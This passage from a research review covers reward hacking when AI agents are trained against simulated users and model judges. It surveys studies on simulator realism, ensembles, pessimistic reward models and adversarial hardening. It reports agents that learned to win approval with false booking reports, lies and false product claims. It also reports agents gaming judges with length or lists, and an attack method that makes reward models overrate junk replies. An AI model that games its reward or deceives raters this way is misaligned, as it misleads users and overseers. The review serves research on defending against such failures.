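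The same two LLM judges supplied the reward in every case. After training, 283 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side, without knowing which assistant wrote which, and picked one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply.

The researchers also used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each, and three other language models judge it against a list of requirements. In the table, the judges' scores run from 0 to 100, and a tie counts as half a win.

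| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with the basic user | Judges' score with the fine-tuned user | WildBench wins over the untrained assistant | People's choices over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with a real opening and a personality | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | not tested |
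| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that simulated user by 20 points, but people chose the trained assistant over the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), about the rate expected by chance. People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time (interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and over the one trained with the basic role-player 57.3% of the time.

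This advantage is real but modest, and it may be smaller outside writing. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player. In math and coding, the two assistants did not differ significantly.

The study changed the conversation partner but kept the same judges, so it can't show how much an error in the judge would matter. However, the judges scored the assistant trained with the basic role-player 12 points higher than the untrained one, even when both talked to the more realistic fine-tuned user, while people had no preference between the two. Participants liked the trained assistant's complete drafts but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. Part of the 12-point gap may therefore reflect qualities that the judges scored more highly than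 people did. Part may also come from the difference in tasks, since the simulated conversations covered far more than writing.

### Too little practice with difficult users

An assistant that had learned its simulated user's quirks should beat other assistants with that user. The assistant trained with the basic role-player did not, scoring 88.5 with that user while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7. With the fine-tuned user, it scored 9.6 points lower than the other assistant. This looks more like a lack of practice than a learned trick. The role-players were clear and cooperative, while the fine-tuned user withheld information and wrote ambiguous messages, as real users do. The assistant trained on role-play with a real opening fell further behind with the fine-tuned user as the conversation went on.

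They also fine-tuned a second simulator, which no assistant had trained with, on later WildChat conversations between people and different chat models. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8 with the second, and the next best assistant scored 76.8.

A larger simulator helped only if it had been fine-tuned on data from real people. Suh and colleagues swapped the role-player with a personality for newer, more capable models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one on WildBench 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% before, and the differences were not significant. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. The larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real users' messages more accurately. More capable role-players presumably write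 more fluently without behaving more like the people they play.

A poor simulator can even be worse than none. The researchers also trained an assistant to write only the next reply in real conversations, using scores from the same judges. On WildBench, it beat all three assistants trained with role-players, winning 57.3% to 63.0% of comparisons, and tied with the one trained on the fine-tuned user. WildBench favors this method because it also asks for a single reply to a real conversation. In tests on whole conversations with a simulated user, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user did better by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

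### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the differences between simulated and real users. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests under company rules. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

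Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare behavior: style of speech, how much information the customer gives at once, requests for clarification, and reactions to trouble. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares the ratings that customers give afterwards. Each behavioral score compares how often a feature occurs among simulated customers (m) and among real ones (h), using the formula

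100 × 2·min(m, h)/(m + h).

Of GPT-4o's messages, 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a politeness score of about 48. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any model, at 76.0. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The behavioral scores use averages over all customers, so a model could match those averages without resembling any individual person.

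Simulated customers tended to state everything at the start and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A real customer might write, "This is ridiculous... why can't you just waive the fees", while a simulated one would politely try another approach. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with a simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

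### Why a generous judge matters

The people and the models also filled in a survey about the agent. GPT-5.1, which the researchers chose as a typical case, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, more than half the width of the scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. But it rated task success 0.15 points lower than people did, although the paper's summary describes the models' feedback as uniformly more positive.

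As with decoupled approval, a bonus that is the same for every reply does no harm in training. But a judge can't add a bonus to a reply that already has the top rating. Suppose people rate a robotic reply 1, a passable one 2 and a natural one 3 on a three-point scale. A judge that adds a point wherever it can rates them 2, 3 and 3. Training on those ratings gives the agent no incentive to improve on the passable reply, and a small, irrelevant bias in the judge, such as one toward longer replies, can decide between the top two.

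Uneven generosity is worse because, if the judge is generous mainly toward polished or reassuring replies, training will produce more of them. Zhou and colleagues report average differences, which don't show how much the generosity depended on the reply, and they didn't train an agent on the ratings. Their results therefore show that the ratings contain modelling error, but not that an agent would find and exploit it.

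Developers also can't assume that a simulator with realistic customer messages will give realistic ratings. In the paper's main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku's ratings came closest to people's, scoring 78.3 out of 100, but it had one of the lowest scores for behavior.

People's ratings can also be wrong. τ-bench automatically checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. When this check recorded a failure, 70.6% of the human customers still judged the task successful. When it recorded a success, 33% judged the task unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues mainly interpret these disagreements as a sign that the check misses what people care about. Some of the check's results are probably wrong, because later audits found faults in this version of the benchmark. But some customers may have thought they had a refund or booking that did not exist, which would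 be inherited error.

### Simulator hacking

An agent can overfit to its simulated user even when its judge can't be flattered. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter customer-service agent on tasks that ended in a database check like τ-bench's. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, and the researchers varied its temperature, which controls how random its wording is. At 0.1 it phrases things nearly the same way each time, and at 1.0 its wording varies.

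The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward during training, and earned it sooner, than the agent trained with the more varied customer. The researchers then tested both agents with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. The success rate of the agent trained with the predictable customer rose at first, peaked in the retail tasks after about 600 to 700 training steps, and then fell sharply. The other agent's success rate held steady or improved, and eventually became the higher of the two. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the agent trained with the predictable customer showed no decline.

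Gao and colleagues found a curve of the same shape for reward models, but theirs arose because the reward itself was wrong. Here the reward came from the database, so the agent could not earn it by pleasing the customer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrases that drew extra hints or helpful answers from the particular model playing the customer. They infer this from the curves, which would look much the same if the agent had merely grown used to one way of talking. They also did not test the agent with real customers, since GPT-4.1 was only simulating one.

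### Practicing with a purpose-built simulator

The newest study, *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), is Meta's attempt to build a simulated user that is both realistic and good for training agents. The researchers first trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on human conversations. They added records in which users reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so the models learned to write a private thought before speaking. Finally, they rewarded the models for showing 13 awkward habits of real users at suitable moments, such as refusing to clarify a request or raising new demands mid-conversation.

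They then trained one agent with the 9-billion-parameter simulator as the user and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The tests covered eight task environments, three of which were not used in training. The agent trained with the new simulator scored higher with all nine users, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10. The difference ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

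In a further version, after each of the agent's replies, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and wrote a note on how the agent could have served the user better. Training then gave more weight to the parts of the reply that looked better in light of the note. The mean rose to 31.09, again with a gain for all nine users. Coaching also lets errors in the simulator affect the agent more directly, because the simulated thoughts may not be what a real user would have thought.

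All nine test users were language models, which may share habits that people lack. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement across simulators can make a result more credible but can't replace a check with people. Suh and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since people preferred the assistant that did best across simulators, but that is a single case.

### Habits and approval

These studies mostly show overfitting to a simulator's habits. A booking assistant trained with customers who always give their travel dates at once may never learn to ask for them. Real customers will find it clumsy, but it hasn't learned to deceive them, and the fault shows as soon as people use it. An assistant that exploits a simulator's approval, however, can learn lies that real customers would also believe, such as the false booking reports.

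An agent can learn the second kind of behavior only if its reward comes from someone's approval. The table sorts the training experiments by whether this was the case, and includes two from earlier sections in which simulated users gave the ratings.

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Tested on | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Two LLM judges, the same for all assistants | People and other simulators | Habits that suit easy users |
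| Zeng and colleagues | A database check | Another simulator | Habits that suit one model, perhaps including ways to get hints |
| Phan and colleagues | Task reward, with coaching in one version | Nine other simulators | Habits that carry over to other simulators |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Simulated users | To win approval by lying and encouraging harm |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customers' ratings | Simulated customers and 200 people | To win approval with false claims about products |

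Only Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment trained an agent on simulated approval and then tested it on real people. People at first rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the better one, so a more realistic simulated customer would not have prevented the problem.

### Whether human data makes the simulator better

Errors in the simulated person matter in practice. In Suh and colleagues' study, changing only the simulator determined whether people noticed any improvement. The study is also the best evidence that fine-tuning on human data reduces those errors, at least for open-ended conversation in English.

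The evidence from customer service is more mixed. Zhou and colleagues included four models that their developers had fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human. These scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat, the source that Suh and colleagues used, and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think these small models could not follow the complicated instructions for each role. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to have the same difficulty, because it learned from open-ended chats and has never seen long task descriptions. Human data seems to help most when it comes from the kind of conversation the agent will have.

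Better instructions are not an easy substitute. Zhou and colleagues told a model how real customers differ from simulated ones and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features became more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Phan and colleagues report that purpose-built simulators match real customers more closely than general-purpose models do. They found that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds with 63.6% of real customers on τ-bench, but with 82.4% to 84.4% of customers played by leading general-purpose models. With purpose-built simulators, the rate stayed within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, part of the gap may come from a better agent rather than easier customers.

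A simulator that copies people well at the start of training may stop doing so as the assistant changes. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A changing assistant steers conversations into situations those records don't cover, where the simulated user may react unrealistically and the assistant can learn to exploit the errors. The researchers suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few more turns, so that fewer errors build up. But an assistant trained only on outcomes a turn or two ahead has little incentive to ask a clarifying question that helps later. Developers could also release each new version to real users and retrain the simulator on the conversations that follow, but they would have to keep collecting human data.

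## Whether ensembles and pessimism close the gap

Training tends to push an agent toward replies unlike those its modelled judge learned from. Developers can look for these replies by training several judges on the same human verdicts and comparing their scores. If the judges disagree sharply about a reply, those verdicts probably weren't enough to determine its score. An ensemble combines the judges' scores into one. Pessimism means scoring a reply low when the judges disagree about it, so the agent gains less from replies that only some of them overrate.

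### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose k judges give a reply the scores R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₖ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- average: A = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ;
- worst case: min Rᵢ, the lowest score;
- variance penalty: A − λ·(1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − A)², where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

A single very high score can pull up the average of the judges' scores, so averaging isn't pessimistic. The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, works as long as at least one judge doesn't overrate the reply. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator applies the same rule to probabilities.

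The table applies the three rules, with λ = 0.5, to invented scores from five judges for the failed booking. The scores have no upper limit.

| Reply | Five judges' scores | Average | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report of the failure | 6, 7, 6, 5, 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Garbled reply | 30, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 2 | −52.6 |
| False report of a booking | 9, 9, 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.8 |

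The garbled reply fools only the first judge, but that judge scores it so high that averaging ranks it above the honest report. Both pessimistic rules reject it. If scores ran only from 0 to 10, the garbled reply would average at most 4, and averaging would be enough to reject it. The false report fools all five judges and wins under every rule. The judges' scores for it are exactly as close together as their scores for the honest report, so they give no reason to suspect it.

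How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five judges wrongly gives top marks to one reply in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, only one reply in 10^15 wrongly gets top marks from all five, and the agent will almost certainly never write one. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate is still one in 1,000, and best-of-n finds such a reply as easily as it would with a single judge.

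The worst-case rule also requires the reward models to share a scale, which human comparisons don't provide. If one model scores every reply to a prompt 10 points higher than another does, both can fit the comparisons equally well, but the lowest score will nearly always come from the second model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small multiple of (r(a) + r(b))² to the training loss for each compared pair, which keeps the two scores centered on zero.

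### The dispute of 2023

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of its labels, because the disagreement rate among human annotators is often about that high. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

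With best-of-n and up to 12,500 replies per prompt, quality never declined under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. Averaging the reward models' scores worked well with clean labels but led to overoptimization with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% better than those of single reward models.

Ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced the decline in quality, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and that larger penalty noticeably lowered quality. Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles effectively counter overoptimization. Ensembles also take fairly little compute, because developers can fine-tune several copies of an existing model instead of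 pretraining a larger one.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less favorable conclusion later the same year. They used people's comparisons of assistant replies and of summaries of Reddit posts, and added a task that rewarded factual summaries. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times. This produced 25 reward models for each task and size, some of which shared the same pretraining.

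The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary replies, but they disagreed once the agent started choosing replies that scored highly. Given 16 replies to the same prompt, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different replies highest more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to score each other's top reply highly, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower, so models that share pretraining seem to share errors.

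Ensembles were more useful when their members had different pretraining. When the largest reward models picked summaries, a larger evaluator preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary output 90% of the time for these ensembles, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and using the lowest score generally worked worse.

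Even the more varied ensembles failed to stop some exploits. After training on assistant replies, the agent wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Agents trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all ensemble members rewarded these changes. They explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the line between good and bad replies, but that far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

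The evaluators may have shared some of these errors. One was a larger reward model trained on the same human data. The other was PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on that data, and it detected more reward hacking.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they tested different kinds of error. Randomly flipped labels give five judges no common pattern to learn, whereas people's preferences contain patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every judge trained on them can exaggerate.

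In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several specialized parts and then merged them into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single judge. The merged model usually led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four separate models under any of the three rules, but its gold scores still declined after their peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the judges, so the test could miss errors that they share.

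### What disagreement reveals

Judge i's score can be written as

Rᵢ = V + h + s + eᵢ,

where V is the true value, h is the inherited error, s is the modelling error that all the judges share, and eᵢ is the judge's own modelling error. Because V, h and s are the same for every judge, they cancel out when the scores are compared, and the variance depends only on the individual errors eᵢ. A penalty on disagreement can therefore detect only modelling error, and only the part of it that differs between judges.

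The answers formatted as lists are an example of s. Lists were equally common among the replies people preferred and those they rejected, so the judges did not learn a preference for lists from people. The false report of a booking is an example of h, which every judge learns from the same deceived customers.

Averaging has the same limit. The table adds averages of five judges to the earlier example, in which an agent keeps the best of 1,000 replies.

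| Judge | True value of the winner | Inherited error | Modelling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of five, half of the modelling variance shared | 2.74 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Average of five, independent modelling errors | 2.84 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Perfect copy of the person | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

As more judges with independent errors join the average, the result approaches the perfect copy, inherited error included.

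A variance penalty would not improve on the average here. When errors follow the same bell curve for every reply, how much the judges disagree about a reply carries no information about whether their average is too high, so the penalty would only add noise. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for real reward models. The correlation between two models' disagreement and a gold model's score was −0.05 for ordinary replies, but −0.70 for replies generated specifically to fool one of the two models. Extreme disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but disagreement is a poor guide to which of two ordinary replies is better.

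An ensemble can detect inherited error if its members learn from people who make different mistakes. Suppose four judges learn from customers who saw only the chat, while a fifth reads the tool log and learns from people who saw both the chat and the log. The false report might score 9, 9, 8, 9 and 0. Its average of 7 is still higher than the honest report's 6, but the worst-case rule gives it 0 and the variance penalty gives it 0.8. The improvement comes from the fifth group's better evidence, and retraining the first four judges with new seeds would not have produced it.

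### Newer forms of pessimism

Instead of comparing several judges, a developer can make one judge pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and adjust it to minimize

[S(best-of-n) − S(reference)] + β·L.

S(best-of-n) is the average score the model gives to the replies that best-of-n selects using the model's own scores, and S(reference) is the average score it gives to a reference policy's replies. L measures how badly the model predicts people's comparisons, and β sets the weight on L. The first part lowers the scores of the replies the model rates highest, while the second keeps its scores consistent with the human data. The model therefore becomes pessimistic where people's comparisons don't determine its scores.

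They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with models of about 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often another language model preferred the agent's summary to one written by a person. The figures in parentheses are the KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
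| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the agent exploited the ordinary reward model so badly that its summaries almost always lost. The pessimistic model prevented this, and the agent wrote good summaries despite moving very far from the reference policy. However, its win rate of 40.8% was hardly better than the 40.2% achieved using the ordinary model with a KL penalty. Head-to-head against agents trained by six other methods, the agent trained with the pessimistic model won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

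Xu and colleagues also prove that, given enough comparisons, the method does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy whose replies the data cover. The proof measures quality by whatever reward produced the human comparisons, so it is a guarantee about H, in the earlier notation. If customers reliably prefer the false report in those comparisons, lowering its score would make the model's predictions worse, so the second part of the objective discourages lowering it.

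Another method detects unusual replies without a second judge. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on typical replies to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one, so its predictions are good for typical replies and poor for unusual ones. At selection time the score becomes r − λ·u, where r is the reward model's score and u is the squared prediction error. The "curiosity" in the title refers to a technique that rewards agents for exploring situations a network predicts badly, whereas this method penalizes badly predicted replies.

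The penalty was tested with up to 512 replies per question, and the chosen answers were checked against the correct ones. On grade-school math problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 replies. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512.

However, picking the most typical reply without using the reward model gave 80.3%, so most of the gain came from avoiding strange replies. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the reward model alone fell to 1.7%, the combination reached 11.0%, and typicality alone reached 22.1%. The reward model's scores were so inaccurate on those tasks that they did harm even when discounted. The method also would not discount a fluent lie of a kind that the agent often writes, because the network will have learned to predict such replies well.

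### When plain averaging is not enough

Ensembles of LLM judges face similar problems. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using judges that scored each answer against a written list of criteria. It then tested the model on HealthBench, a set of health questions with its own grading criteria.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
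|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores worked worse than using DeepSeek's alone. The researchers then dropped answers on which the two scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of the total. A dropped answer receives the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. This raised the score to 0.347, although its margin of error overlaps those of the best single judges.

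The method with the largest improvement also weighted each judge by its confidence. Each judge assigned probabilities to the ratings 1 to 5, and the researchers used the mean of this distribution as its score and 1/(1 + variance) as its weight. A judge that split its probability between 1 and 5 therefore counted for less than one that put nearly all of it on 3. Confidence weighting helped only when the researchers also dropped disputed answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not significant.

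Dropping a disputed answer is milder than the worst-case rule. In the tool log example, the fifth judge's 0 would remove the false report from training without penalizing the agent. The researchers warn that dropping disputed answers could exclude cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss.

Judges from different companies can also share a bias. The untrained model's answers averaged about 1,600 characters, but after training against any one of four judges, they averaged between about 3,000 and 4,700. If the judges agree that longer is better, discarding the cases where they disagree won't remove that bias. For one of the judges, a length penalty brought the average back to about 1,800 characters without lowering the score, but the researchers had to notice the bias first.

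### The cost of too much pessimism

A pessimistic judge also marks down good but unusual replies. Suppose the assistant finds a seat on a partner airline, which none of its training conversations mention. Four judges score the reply 9, 9, 8 and 9, and one misunderstands it and gives it 0. The false report received the same scores when only the fifth judge knew about the tool log, so no rule that uses only the scores can accept the good reply and reject the false report. The worst-case rule rejects both, and the average ranks both above the honest report.

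Too much caution can lower performance. In Xu and colleagues' results, adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, because the agent could no longer reach good summaries that were far from the reference policy. With Yu and colleagues' method, accuracy at 512 replies rose steadily from 71.2% to 81.0% as they put more weight on caution, then dipped to 79.8% when they ignored the reward model entirely. Developers need a reliable measure of true quality to tune the strength of the penalty, and they lack one when they need a modelled judge.

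Liu and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the threshold for dropping answers. On a sample of 1,000 health questions, the untrained model scored 0.266 and plain averaging gave 0.314. Dropping 5% of answers raised the score to 0.330, but dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251, which is worse than no training. Dropping 2% gave 0.273, which is worse than plain averaging. Since dropping 2% hurt but dropping 5% helped, chance differences between training runs seem to account for some of these results.

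### Hardening the judge

Instead of discounting a judge's doubtful scores, developers can search for its mistakes and correct them. Bukharin and colleagues train a second agent to attack the reward model. For each prompt, the attacker looks for a reply that maximizes

R₁ − λR₂, provided that R₁ > T.

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and T is the average R₁ for an ordinary model's replies. The attacker looks for replies with R₁ above T and a very low R₂.

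The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to replies with no punctuation and to replies with random text in the middle. One test counted the attack as successful if a gold model scored the attacker's reply below an ordinary one. The attack worked on all the prompts in that test, while older attacks, which changed a few words or the style of a reply, worked on at most 19%.

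The researchers then added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data, each as the loser in a comparison with an ordinary reply, and trained a new reward model from scratch without collecting new human verdicts. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find replies that worked. Agents could train against the hardened model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit it.

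This method uses disagreement to find mistakes, so, like an ensemble, it misses errors that the reward models share. If both models overrate answers formatted as lists or false reports of bookings, the attacker is not rewarded for producing them. The agent in training may also search differently from the attacker, so it could find exploits even if the attacker finds no more after two rounds.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports smaller gains from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Agents trained against the hardened reward model stayed closer to their starting policy. An LLM judge preferred their replies 46.5% of the time and those of agents trained against the ordinary model 42.5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. With twice the KL penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%.

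A developer can also keep retraining the judge while the agent learns. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested this while training a user simulator. Part of its reward came from a small network that estimated whether a person or the simulator had written the user's messages. When they kept this network fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They then retrained the network every 25 steps on an even mix of the simulator's latest and earlier conversations.

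The table shows how often a finished simulator's conversations fooled at least one of three separate detectors.

| Source of the naturalness reward | Conversations that fooled a detector |
|---|---|
| Simulator before reinforcement learning | 68.2% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% |
| Fixed network | 11.3% |
| LLM judge that rated conversations | 14.0% |
| LLM judge that compared them with real ones | 24.5% |
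| Network retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

The fixed judges did more harm than having no naturalness reward. Retraining the judges prevented this but left the simulator only slightly better than it started, so the main benefit was keeping the simulator natural while other rewards taught it to follow its task. A detector trained specifically on the finished simulator still recognized it easily, giving its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, compared with 96.4% for real conversations.

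Retraining is also unusually easy here because Gul and colleagues always know which conversations came from people. They can correct the judge every 25 steps without asking anyone to rate a conversation. The booking assistant's judge can't learn from facts like these unless it has access to the reservation system. New ratings from customers who had seen only the chat would not help.

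## Whether a fooled model is easier to catch than a manipulated person

Retraining a judge corrects only the mistakes that somebody has found. If developers could spot a model's mistakes much more easily than manipulation of a person, replacing the person would be worthwhile even if the agent still exploited the model, because developers could fix the exploit before release.

### What each check can reveal

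Let L be the verdict of a live judge whom the agent has influenced, and let H be the verdict that person would have given without the influence. With V again the true value, the live judge's error splits much as the model's did:

L − V = (L − H) + (H − V).

Both judges share the inherited error, H − V, but the live judge has the effect of the influence, L − H, in place of the modelling error. Researchers can estimate the modelling error from ratings by people who had no part in the training. The effect of the influence is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what verdict an influenced customer would have given without the influence. Other customers' verdicts are a rough substitute, since their tastes and travel plans differ.

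If fresh people also approve a bad reply, only an independent fact, such as the entry in the airline's reservation system, can expose it.

| What went wrong | Fresh people read the same reply | The judge also sees a record the agent did not write | Comparison with an independent fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model overrates a reply that people dislike | Reveals it | Rarely helps | Reveals it only if the reply is also wrong |
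| The model copies a human weakness, such as a liking for confident answers | Misses it | Rarely helps | Reveals it if the answer is wrong |
| The agent gave the judge false evidence | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The agent changed what a live judge wants | May reveal it | Rarely helps | Misses it |

When an assistant talks a customer out of wanting to visit New York, nothing in the booking records contradicts the customer's thumbs-up. A new reader of the transcript might notice the pressure, or might also be persuaded that the weather is bad.

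Checking the model's ratings against fresh people's also reveals less as the model gets better at copying people. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, a fresh person's verdict would reveal half of the imperfect model's overrating of the winning reply, but none of the perfect copy's.

### Rerunning a model, questioning a person

Developers can measure modelling error with human verdicts held out of the model's training. *TellOnce* (2026), which concerns coding assistants that learn from corrections, tests its simulated users this way. Its test set contains 357 moments when five AI researchers corrected an assistant and 433 similar moments when they did not. When the real person had made a correction, the simulated user identified the preference behind it 66.8% of the time. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of options and predicted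 the rest with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers considered this useful for early diagnosis but too inaccurate to replace people. Neither test involved an agent that had searched for the model's mistakes, so the errors would probably be larger after an agent had trained against the model.

A model also allows experiments that are impossible with one person, who either hears a remark or doesn't. A developer can pause a simulated conversation just before the assistant mentions the weather, copy the simulated customer, and continue once with the remark and once without it. The difference between the two final ratings is the effect of the remark, and it directly measures the simulated customer's L − H.

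The same approach works on single replies. If deleting three paragraphs of apology lowers a reply's score from 8 to 5, the judge was rewarding the apology. Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to an agent's outputs during training. A developer testing people this way would need a separate group of readers for each version.

People also often fail to notice when their own choices have been altered. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. The researchers then swapped 200 of these choices, treating the rejected reply as the preferred one. Participants detected only 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Some who noticed nothing still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had not forgotten it entirely. This is indirect evidence about manipulation,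 because the researchers made the swaps and no agent was trying to persuade anyone. Still, a developer who asks customers whether an assistant changed their minds shouldn't expect reliable answers.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

Reviewers can catch a fooled model only if the exploit looks bad to them. Wen and colleagues think it usually looks bad when an agent is gaming only an automatic reward. They cite a video-game boat that went in circles to hit the same target repeatedly, and a summarizer whose barely readable summaries scored well on an automatic measure. Those rewards were very unlike a person's judgment. Reward models trained on human preferences are closer to it, and Wen and colleagues tested what reviewers catch after a model is trained against one.

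They trained agents on reading questions and programming problems, then recruited 35 people to check the reading answers and 10 students to check the programs. The people checking reading answers saw the agent's choice and argument, and had 3 minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked. Neither group knew whether an output came from the trained agent or from the version before training.

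| Task | Automatic judge used in training | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before and after | Reviewers' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on verdicts about similar answers | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

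The 24.1% and 18.3% increases in accepted errors in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases. Their overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points, while the agents' answers became barely more accurate.

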